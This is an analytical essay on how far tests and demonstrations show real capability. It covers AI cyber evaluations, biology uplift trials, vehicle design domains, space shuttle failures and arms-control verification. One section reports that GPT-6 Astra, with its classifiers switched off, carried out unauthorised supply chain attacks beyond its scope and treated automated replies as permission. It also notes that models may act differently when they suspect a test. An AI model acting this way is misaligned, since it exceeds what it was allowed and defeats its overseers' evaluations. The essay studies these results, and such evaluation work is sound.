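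Tests on real products are a useful check on the simulations. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran GPT-6 Astra on challenges that used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

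An attacker who wants to use Astra without its filters has to steal the model, get help from inside OpenAI, or bypass the filters. An open-weight model of similar ability would remove that obstacle. Haigh expects one during 2027, since AISI has found that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. The delay may be longer for whole attacks, because AISI found a wider gap on its cyber ranges than on short, separate hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. AISI also cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

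### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

On the ranges, AISI told the models to attack, so the results show what the models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names two ways the model could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could act without authorisation. To judge the second risk, evaluators also need to know what the model is inclined to do when nobody has asked for an attack.

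AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before its public release and published the findings in September 2026. It switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block cyberattacks. The tests recorded supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra completed such attacks on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. No live system was involved.

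A single completed attack shows that the model can carry one out in the simulation. The percentage is harder to interpret because it combines ability with inclination:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

A model that tried in every run and succeeded 29.2% of the time would get Astra's score, and so would one that tried in only 29.2% of runs and always succeeded. The second model would be less reckless than the first but more skilled, and so more dangerous whenever it acted. The gap between Astra and Sol could come from differences in how often they tried, how often their attempts succeeded, or both. AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unauthorised attack activities than the older models, which suggests that it was more inclined to try. GPT-5.5 may never have made a serious attempt, so its score of zero doesn't show that it lacked the ability.

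What a test shows also depends on which safeguard the evaluators remove. A classifier is separate from the model, so switching it off removes a barrier without changing the model's own tendencies. AISI's result is therefore still evidence about Astra's tendencies. If AISI had fine-tuned away the model's tendency to refuse, the test might have been a better measure of ability, but it would have provided little evidence about how the version on sale tends to behave.

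Inclinations also depend on the situation. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI had given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for an unusual route. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

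AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might misbehave more if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less if it thinks somebody is watching. This weakens the evidence about inclination more than the evidence about ability, because a model that completes a simulated attack has shown the skill whatever it believed at the time. The skill may still not transfer fully to real attacks, since real developers could be harder to fool than simulated ones.

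OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be accurate because the situations were different, but neither shows which model behaves better in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

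### Novices in a laboratory

In all these tests, a model worked largely alone on a computer. But many of the worst fears about AI involve a person using a model's advice to do something physical, and testing the model alone doesn't measure how well that person understands and carries out the advice.

CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a plan for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan of those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. This is a large effect, but the participants only had to produce a document.

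Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. If AI had doubled the true success rate, to about 13%, a trial this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 did not enable most novices to do the work, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it provides little evidence about experts. In August 2026, for instance, specialists who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria synthesised nearly 300 candidates, 16 of which worked, as CSIS reports.

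There appears to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026, so the older result may understate what novices could do now. However, a better model doesn't give anyone manual skill or materials.

### Matching the claim to the change

Given its conditions, each test supports a claim about a particular attacker, target or user, but not the broader conclusion people often draw from it.

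| What differed from normal use | Claim supported | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators switched off the filters | Someone who removes or evades the filters could use the ability | An ordinary customer could do the same |
| OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks | In 2025, even a skilled attacker would probably have got less from it than o3 could already do | Nobody will ever get more from the published weights |
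| The Last Ones had no defenders | Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access | It can take over a well-defended one |
| Zero Energy had strong controls but no security team, and the models started with internal access | Both Astra models can find their own way through this hardened network | They can reliably break into any hardened organisation from outside |
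| AISI gave Astra chances to attack beyond its scope in a simulation, with classifiers off | Astra can carry out such attacks there, and sometimes does so without being asked | Astra would do so at the same rate in ordinary use |
| Novices used AI models in a real laboratory | Models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete the work | Newer models would not help, or experts would gain nothing |

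## How far do results reach beyond the conditions a system was designed for?

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an undefended network but not on a hardened one. Anyone who relies on a demonstration has to apply it to conditions that differ from the test, so it helps to know beforehand which conditions the evidence covers. Makers of self-driving vehicles have developed a detailed way to record those conditions.

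### How engineers write an envelope down

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives engineers a common scheme for listing these conditions. It applies mainly to vehicles that can drive themselves only in some circumstances. A vehicle at level 5, the highest level of automation, could operate everywhere, so its domain would be unlimited.

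The makers of a driverless shuttle bus for a hospital site might design it for roads with a limit of 30 km/h, daylight, and nothing worse than light rain. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, argues that engineers have to define these operating conditions before they can establish what the system can and can't do. Users need to know this to avoid misusing the system.

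But a tester can't work out from "light rain" how much water to spray at the bus, or how well the bus has to drive in it. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, proposed an "operating envelope specification" in 2021 to fill this gap. The design domain describes what the manufacturer intended, and the specification adds a way to measure the vehicle's surroundings, along with criteria for judging how well it performs in them. Ed Griffor of NIST gives keeping an acceptable distance from other vehicles as an example of a criterion. For the imaginary bus, the specification might require it to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead in up to 4 mm of rain an hour.

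Even with a precise specification, testing remains a large problem. NIST observed that we know how to test human drivers but not yet software drivers. A short driving test works fairly well for people because examiners have long experience of how those who pass go on to drive, but nobody has comparable experience with each new version of a program.

### What lies beyond the line

The bus's limit may be 4 mm because its sensors stop detecting pedestrians at 5 mm, because it never rained harder during the tests, or because an insurer chose the number. The written envelope would look the same in each case. It marks the range in which somebody has evidence that the bus performs well enough but, like the lorry's rating, does not show where failure begins. The SM-3 Block IIA, for example, hit a mock ICBM outside its envelope.

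Suppose the bus gets through one storm at 8 mm an hour. The trip is evidence of what the bus can do even though the storm exceeded the limit, but it isn't enough on its own to justify raising the limit to 8 mm. How much the makers can conclude depends on whether they know why the bus got through. Two space shuttle accidents illustrate what can happen when engineers don't know why a system has worked.

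### How damage became a safety margin

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its two booster rockets leaked. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm).

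That flight succeeded, and so did later ones with damaged rings. Engineers began to work out how much damage they could accept. By March 1984 they had calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still seal. NASA concluded in its problem report that the erosion was no reason to hold up launches.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. By his account, officials preparing for Challenger's last flight noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. The officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

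If a bridge has a safety factor of three, its beams can bear three times the expected load without damage. Feynman argues that if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and had no safety factor at all, even though the bridge is still standing. The designers of the O-rings expected no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that they had misunderstood the joint.

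The calculation of maximum erosion had the same weakness. Engineers assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, and chose 0.58 because it fitted data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it. Feynman concluded from this scatter alone that erosion could reasonably be double the prediction. The unpredictable strength of the gas jet added further uncertainty.

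On a flight in April 1985, one ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, more than the supposed maximum of 0.090. The ring never sealed, and the gas damaged the backup ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, told the commission that the limit applied only if the ring sealed. The engineers had therefore calculated how much damage a working seal could suffer, but not what would happen if it failed. The astronaut Sally Ride, another commission member, suggested that an error in the analysis of the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the similar analysis of the joints between segments.

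Mulloy answered that a weak leak check had probably hidden a bad seal, and that technicians now checked at higher pressure. This explanation was reasonable, but forcing air into the joints at higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could then come through. As the test pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. The early flights were thus evidence about joints that had been tested at lower pressure.

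Challenger's last flight was even further outside past experience in temperature. Its seals were at about 31°F (−1°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past seals in both boosters. Even the test firings on the ground had gone no lower than 40°F (4°C).

The 24 earlier flights had all survived, but that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 12%. Feynman reports that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. There had been too few flights to show which estimate was right. The damage to the rings was better evidence, and it varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. A ring that survived with a third of its radius gone showed that this was possible under that flight's conditions. But engineers didn't know what controlled the depth of the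 burn, so they had no basis for saying how deep the next one would go.

### Moving the limit to fit the record

Feynman found a similar pattern in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. In civil aviation, a crack in a turbine blade counts as a failure under this rule.

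One set of blades in a fuel pump was found cracked at 1,375 seconds, after adjusting for engine power, and NASA then set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials defended this limit as less than half the 3,800 seconds that another set had run without cracks. But the two other sets that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Inspectors had last found the first set free of cracks at 1,100 seconds, so its cracks could have started at any time after that, and cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds in later tests. Officials also argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure. No blade had fractured yet, so by that definition there had been no failures.

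A limit set this way looks like an envelope but provides much less assurance. A proper limit leaves a margin between the tested range and the range of use, but NASA set this one at a point where damage had already occurred.

Engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia relied too heavily on a model's record with small debris. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing during its launch in January 2003. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which was based on tests with far smaller pieces of debris. It predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this partly because Crater tended to overestimate damage from small debris, but nobody had shown that it would also overestimate damage from a large piece. The foam had broken the wing's leading edge, which was not made of tiles, and Columbia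 and its crew were lost on re-entry.

### Does a general-purpose model have an envelope?

A company that offers an AI model for any task is like one that offers a level 5 vehicle, which is meant to drive itself in all conditions. The company cannot have tested the model on every task. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that without a defined envelope nobody can properly evaluate such a model's safety, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

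Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes operational design domains for AI. An assessor would describe each use under five headings:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the components and interfaces through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics such as age and disability
- assets such as data and money

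The assessor would then look for hazards within that use, and repeat the exercise for the next one.

A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters might limit it to letters in English about adult patients, and have a doctor check every summary. Testers could then collect letters that fit these conditions, and a good score on advising parents about a baby's fever would not count as evidence. The conditions describe the hospital's use of the model, so the model's developer, who may never have heard of the hospital, could not have written them.

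This approach seems sensible for ordinary customers, but it does less to prevent misuse, since a criminal has no reason to stay within the stated domain. The hospital may also find it hard to tell when it has left the domain, because nothing marks a letter as unlike those in the test, whereas a bus can detect rain with a gauge.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in terms such as fog, rain and road markings, but a machine-learning system works on arrays of numbers, so its real limits may depend on features that no human would think to list. In one of their examples, an image-recognition program classified street art on a building as a bus. Fog, by contrast, may hinder a human driver more than the program.

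In 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The system kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time. Someone who had listed "pedestrians" and "bicycles" in the design domain might have believed it covered this situation.

Ryan and McDermid propose still using the human description to design the system, then testing the trained model to find where it actually works. Safety engineers could use other parts of the system to handle gaps between the two, and retrain the model only if a gap posed a serious risk that they couldn't handle better another way. The researchers say they don't know how feasible this is. Retraining can change where the model works, so the safety engineers may have to revise their work after an update.

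Ryan and McDermid note that standards for autonomous systems are nevertheless converging on formal design domains, citing guidance from the European aviation regulator among others. The documents that accompany general-purpose models often offer looser guidance. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, cautions against extrapolating from alignment tests but does not specify the limits of the evidence.

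Even if nobody has specified the conditions a general-purpose model is designed for, people have tested it in some range of tasks and conditions. Customers need to know how far their own use differs from that range.

### When the test and the use have different mixes

Wu and colleagues provide a way to measure one kind of difference. Suppose 1% of the letters in the model's test contained scanned handwriting, but 20% of the hospital's letters do. Suppose also that the model makes a serious error on 1% of typed letters and 40% of handwritten ones. It will then make serious errors on 1.4% of letters in the test and 8.8% at the hospital.

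If the hospital knows both mixes, it can correct for the difference by weighting each test letter by its type's share in use divided by that type's share in the test. A handwritten letter then counts 20 times, and a typed one about 0.81 times. The corrected average is right in the long run, but it depends heavily on the few handwritten letters. A test of 1,000 letters contains about ten of them, and each extra error among them adds two percentage points to the corrected average.

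Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests that is sure to be enough grows in proportion to

1 + χ² = Σ p(z)² / q(z)

Here p(z) is the share of inputs of type z in use, q(z) is their share in the test, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the first mix departs from the second. For the hospital, the sum is

0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99 = 4 + 0.646 ≈ 4.6

If 1,000 letters with the hospital's own mix would be enough, the hospital would need about 4,600 with the test's mix to get the same guarantee. The number needed rises steeply as handwritten letters become rarer in the test.

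| Handwritten letters in the test | Factor when 20% of letters in use are handwritten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 41 |
| None | No number of tests is enough |

The last row differs in kind from the others. A model that makes no errors on a million typed letters may still fail on every handwritten one, so its error rate at the hospital could be anywhere from almost zero to 20%. Testing another million typed letters would not narrow this range. Somebody has to test handwritten letters or give a reason to think the model reads them as well as typed ones.

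The factor is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular model may need fewer tests. But Wu and colleagues also prove that, under a condition on how the two mixes overlap, evaluators who draw their tests at random from a fixed mix cannot in general do much better. Changing the mix can reduce the number of tests. If 1% of the letters at one hospital are handwritten and 20% at another, a single test set with 10.5% handwritten letters serves both, with a factor of about 1.1 for each. Uses with nothing in common cannot share tests this way, so ten of them may need roughly ten times as many tests as one.

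A gap in the test matters less for the average error rate if the missing inputs are rare in use. Inputs that make up 0.1% of use can add at most 0.1 percentage points to that rate. The gap still matters if a single error could be disastrous.

All this assumes that evaluators know at least roughly how people will use the system. Wu and colleagues assume they know the task family fully, and leave more realistic cases for later work. The hospital can count its own letters, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such record of how next year's customers will use it.

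### Rules with hidden exceptions

A claim about every case, such as that a model always obeys a safety rule, is false if it has even one exception, like the faulty pair in the earlier addition example. Wu and colleagues compare two programs to show why such exceptions can be hard to find. One program never fails, while the other fails only on one unbroken run of inputs at a random place in the list of all possible inputs. An evaluator who can only submit inputs and look at the results will see identical behaviour unless a test lands in that run.

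For example, there are about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below 2²⁰, which is roughly a million. Suppose the faulty program gets 1,001 consecutive pairs wrong when the pairs are listed in order. Even 270 million tests have less than a one-in-four chance of including any of those pairs. If they include none, the evaluator can't tell the faulty program from the correct one, and any estimate of the number of failures will be off by more than 500 for at least one of the two.

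The faulty program can be as simple as one that checks whether the input lies between two numbers and misbehaves if it does. So even if the program's size is limited, the number of tests an evaluator needs may far exceed the program's length.

The theorem shows that such a program can exist, but gives no reason to think that ordinary training often produces one. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. A fault that affects one sum in a billion matters mainly if an opponent can search for it or a developer might have planted it.

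Knowing how a system works can make it much easier to predict its behavior in untested cases. Suppose an evaluator knows that a program checks certain fixed positions in a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones there is odd. Two such programs that check different sets of positions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a program that checks the wrong positions has only about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. Each test is informative about untested strings because the evaluator knows how the cases are connected. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model handles arithmetic or safety rules.

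### Predicting the next result

When evaluators lack such knowledge, they can still propose a connection between easy and hard cases and test whether it holds. Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to do this by plotting success against difficulty and extending the curve to untested cases. Engineers similarly estimate a material's strength without loading it until it breaks.

Suppose the hospital decides beforehand to rank letters by difficulty, d, according to how many separate illnesses and treatments they mention. Suppose also that the model's true chance of writing a correct summary is

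p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − 6))

| Difficulty | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

The percentages fall unevenly, but the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by one at each step, from 3 at difficulty 3 to 2 at difficulty 4 and 1 at difficulty 5. An evaluator who has tested only those three levels can extend the straight line and predict 0 at difficulty 6, which is a 50% chance of success. The evaluator should write this prediction down before testing level 6, because it is easy to find a curve that fits results already known.

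Even if the curve is correct, its predictions have wide margins. With 100 letters at each of the first three levels, and results close to the true rates, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 31 to 69% at level 6 and from below 1% to about 30% at level 9. So it makes sense to predict one level ahead, test that level, and refit the curve with the new result before predicting the next. Fifty successes in 100 at level 6 would support both the curve and the scale of difficulty, while ten would show that one or the other was wrong.

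The prediction could be wrong if performance drops suddenly beyond the tested levels. Suppose letters at level 6 and above are so long that the hospital's software cuts off the last page, and the model then always leaves out something important. The true success rate is zero from level 6 onwards, but results at levels 3 to 5 are unaffected, so the evaluator would fit the same curve and still predict 50%. Testing more letters at those three levels would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

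In Thiokol's own experiments, O-ring performance dropped sharply between 75°F and 50°F. In 1985 its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart as a rocket joint would, and timed how long the rubber took to follow. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A straight line through these two results predicts a gap of 4.8 seconds at 50°F. At that temperature, the ring had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

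Someone who understands a system may foresee when a trend will stop holding. An engineer who knew how rubber stiffens would not have trusted the straight line, and a programmer who knew the software's page limit would have predicted the failure at level 6. Such knowledge is patchy for language models, and Voudouris and colleagues describe their method as a scaffold for a future science of measurement. Until that science exists, the main reason to trust a curve is that its past predictions were right, and this justifies trusting it only for the kinds of change it has already predicted.

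Statistical models of this kind already exist in AI evaluation, but many estimate each question's difficulty from how often other systems fail it. Voudouris and colleagues object that this score doesn't explain what makes a question hard, so evaluators can't use it to judge a question that no system has tried. Adding stronger or weaker systems to the comparison also changes the score. A count of illnesses in a letter has neither problem, although it may have little to do with what is difficult for the AI model.

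A tested curve also helps in interpreting a surprising success. If the curve gives a perfect summary of a level 9 letter about once in 21 attempts, seeing one gives the hospital little reason to change its view. Three perfect summaries in three attempts would happen only about once in 10,000 sets of three. If the presenter didn't pick those three from a larger number, either the curve is wrong near level 9 or something about the demonstration made the letters easier than their level suggests. The hospital could find out which by testing the model on ordinary letters at levels 7 and 8.

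## How much should an official disclaimer change our minds?

A hospital that doubts a model's surprising summary can test the model on more letters. People who hear about a foreign missile test or an accident at an AI company can rarely repeat the event, so they have to rely partly on the responsible body's account. That account often includes a disclaimer that the event should not be taken as evidence of a standing capability. Many disclaimers are true, but even a true one may give little information about what the system can do.

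### What the speaker denies

Official disclaimers often deny an intent. In early 1973 the Soviet Union began building new missile silos, although it had agreed the year before not to start any more ICBM launchers. It said the silos were for launch control. According to a Pentagon paper attached to James Connor's White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976), American analysts couldn't confirm this at first, but they gathered more intelligence and decided it was probably true. They still worried, because they had found no feature that would clearly prevent the Soviet Union from putting missiles in the silos later. It would have about 150 such silos if it built them for its whole missile force.

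American denials of intent did not reassure the Soviet Union either. From 1973 the United States put large prefabricated shelters over some of its own silos while crews worked on them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the work, and the United States replied that they were there because of the weather. According to a 1979 State Department report in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the Americans maintained that they had done nothing wrong, but they cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. The Soviet Union could then see the silos for itself instead of relying on the American explanation.

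Other disclaimers concern how the system was configured. The Missile Defense Agency said it had specially modified the three missiles it prepared for the 2008 satellite shot, and AI companies often say a model was running without its safeguards. Readers learn which version of the system succeeded, but they may not learn how hard it would be to make the same change again.

An official statement that a demonstration couldn't be repeated would bear directly on standing capability, but the usual wording is ambiguous. "One-time" can mean that the speaker is unable to repeat the demonstration or doesn't plan to, and only the first meaning is about ability. A promise not to repeat something may even suggest confidence. The Federation of American Scientists essay argues that the United States would almost certainly not have given up destructive anti-satellite tests in 2022 if it had doubted its ability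 to disrupt an enemy's satellites in wartime.

Finally, an organization may deny that the result is relevant to normal use, as ARC Prize did when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. When a model is tested without filters, for example, such a denial may be right for an ordinary customer but wrong for someone who expects thieves to steal the model.

### How far a denial should move us

To decide how much a disclaimer is worth, we can ask how likely the body would be to issue it in each case, with the capability and without it. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. To update a belief, we multiply the odds by it:

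odds against the capability, after the statement = odds before × P(statement | no capability) / P(statement | capability)

Suppose a defence ministry would issue a disclaimer in 95% of cases where it lacks the capability and in 80% of cases where it has it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If we started at even odds, a disclaimer would raise the probability that the ministry lacks the capability from 50% to 54%. In 200 cases, half with the capability and half without, we would hear 175 disclaimers, 80 of them from ministries that had it.

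An inspection can provide much stronger evidence than a disclaimer. Suppose inspectors find nothing in 90% of cases where the capability is absent, but in only 10% of cases where it is present, because the equipment is hard to hide. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely without the capability as with it. If we started at even odds, a report that they found nothing should make us 90% confident that the capability is absent.

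After an impressive demonstration, we would seldom start at even odds. The table shows the probability that the ministry has the capability.

| Before | After the disclaimer | After an inspection that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 90% | 88% | 50% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 92% |

It would take 13 independent disclaimers of this quality to provide as much evidence as one such inspection, and disclaimers from officials reading the same briefing note aren't independent.

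Silence from this ministry would be more informative than its denial. It stays silent in 5% of cases without the capability and 20% of cases with it. If we start at even odds, silence should therefore raise our probability that it has the capability to 80%. In practice, the ministry may be silent for an unrelated reason, such as a policy of never discussing tests.

These percentages are invented, and nobody is likely to measure the real ones. Even without numbers, it is useful to ask whether the body would have said the same thing anyway. Even an honest disclaimer can be weak evidence about what a system can do. An honest government that wants only a missile defence will say so whether or not its interceptors can also hit satellites. Its statement is evidence of what it wants, but the likelihood ratio for the anti-satellite ability is about 1.

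Inspections can be worthless too, for instance when the only change is new software in a sealed missile.

### A rule about tests instead of motives

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the reasoning was that if one side built a defence against long-range nuclear missiles, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two small defended areas, and from 1974 only one, with at most 100 interceptors.

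The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty didn't restrict defences against aircraft, which created an obvious loophole. A country could build a large network of air-defence missiles and radars, say truthfully that they were for shooting down bombers, and upgrade them later. A State Department analysis of the treaty explained that the parties could have air defences but could not test or convert them for an ABM role. Article VI banned both giving other systems the ability to counter strategic missiles and testing them "in an ABM mode". Outsiders have some chance of seeing a test, though they can't see an ability directly.

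The treaty did not define an ABM-mode test, so the United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union had not agreed to. Under that definition, a radar counted as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements of a strategic missile, or a target flying like one, during re-entry.

The definition soon mattered, because in 1973 the Americans detected a radar signal like that of the SA-5, an air-defence system, during Soviet missile tests. By early 1975 they were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking strategic missiles in flight, and they raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance. The Soviet side replied that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode. It said the SA-5 radar was there as instrumentation, to measure the tests, and that the treaty did not limit instrumentation.

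The Americans had seen no more of this tracking since late February 1975, and in April they said they were willing to consider the matter closed. They never established what the radar had been for. The Pentagon paper that Connor circulated says the radar could have been taking permitted measurements, but the tracking could also have been part of an SA-5 upgrade or a way to collect data for a new defence.

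In November 1978 the two governments agreed on what counts as testing a radar in an ABM mode. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*, a radar has been tested this way if it has tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit. Tracking such a missile alongside an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor also counts. A test against a practice target counts too if the relevant part of the target's path resembles a strategic missile's.

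The statement also dealt with the Soviet explanation for the SA-5. Both sides promised not to use air-defence radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles, even as instrumentation, or test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time. The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) later tightened this by requiring each side to refrain from launching strategic missiles towards a range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment was operating there.

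Under the improved rule, if an SA-5 radar tracked another strategic missile in this way, the Americans would no longer have to work out why. The rule applied whether or not the interceptor hit, so a country also couldn't escape it by missing on purpose or describing a success as a failure.

But to apply the rule's exemptions, an observer still had to know what a radar was doing and sometimes what it was for. The rule exempted radars for early warning and for tracking objects in space, and radars built and used only as instrumentation. It also exempted some radars when a missile merely passed through their view, which *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* says would not count as tracking.

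The rule was also limited because an untested system may still have the ability. The State Department reported in 1979 that it had seen no test of the SA-5's missile against strategic missiles. Since the Americans were watching closely, this was fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union had not run such a test, but weaker evidence that the missile could not have hit a strategic missile.

That problem became the main dispute in the 1990s, when the United States wanted advanced defences against shorter-range missiles. It proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km/s. Strategic missiles reportedly reach at least 7 km/s. Russia objected that American interceptors might be able to hit its missiles without having been tested against them, so it also wanted a limit on the interceptors' own speed.

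The compromise of September 1997 was closer to the American position. Neither side would test these defences against targets faster than 5 km/s or with a range above 3,500 km. Systems with interceptors no faster than 3 km/s would comply automatically if their tests stayed within those limits. Faster interceptors had to meet the same target limits and could not be based in space, but each country would otherwise judge for itself whether its systems complied. The two sides also agreed to announce tests in advance and exchange data every year, including the highest speed their interceptors had reached.

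These target limits mostly restricted what the owner could learn. If an interceptor regularly hits targets at 5 km/s, it may also hit one at 7 km/s, but a general who has never seen it do so would be unwise to rely on it. Russia's planners, however, had to allow for the possibility that it would hit the faster target, and a lack of tests at that speed could only partly reassure them.

The 1997 agreements didn't last long enough to show how well they worked. President Clinton had still not sent them to the Senate in April 2000, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. If the agreements' limits had still applied in 2020, they would almost certainly have ruled out that year's test of the SM-3 against a mock ICBM.

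### China's missile tests

On 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at a height of 865 km. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) counts more than 3,500 pieces of trackable debris from the test. The missile, known to American intelligence as the SC-19, was similar to a missile-defence interceptor. None of the launches that followed created lasting debris, and China did not describe any of them as an anti-satellite test.

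| Date | Chinese description | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2010 | Test of technology for intercepting missiles in mid-flight | The US military confirmed the event. The interceptor apparently hit a ballistic missile at about 250 km, and analysts believe it was an SC-19. |
| 27 January 2013 | Another test of the same kind | It resembled the 2010 test. Analysts suspect an SC-19 but have not confirmed it. |
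| 13 May 2013 | Scientific experiment that released barium powder above 10,000 km | Analysts put the rocket's highest point at about 30,000 km. An earlier satellite photograph showed what looked like a mobile missile launcher at the site. |
| 23 July 2014 | Land-based missile interception | The United States called it an anti-satellite test. Neither government published supporting details. |

The public evidence contradicts China's account most clearly for the launch of May 2013. Outsiders could estimate the rocket's path, and satellite images showed no known space rocket at the site that matched the Chinese description. Brian Weeden, an analyst at Secure World Foundation, concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" a test of the rocket for a new anti-satellite weapon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Claims China Space Launch Was ASAT Weapon Test*. In a later fact sheet,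 the foundation says the evidence fits such a test better than a scientific one, but there is no public proof. This kind of evidence is more like an inspection than an official statement, because a rocket's height is hard to fake.

Much less is publicly known about July 2014. *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting Another ASAT Test* (2014) reprints the State Department's announcement that China had carried out "a non-destructive test of a missile designed to destroy satellites". The department said the same system had destroyed the satellite in 2007. A Chinese embassy spokesman told SpaceNews that any connection with an anti-satellite test was "entirely groundless".

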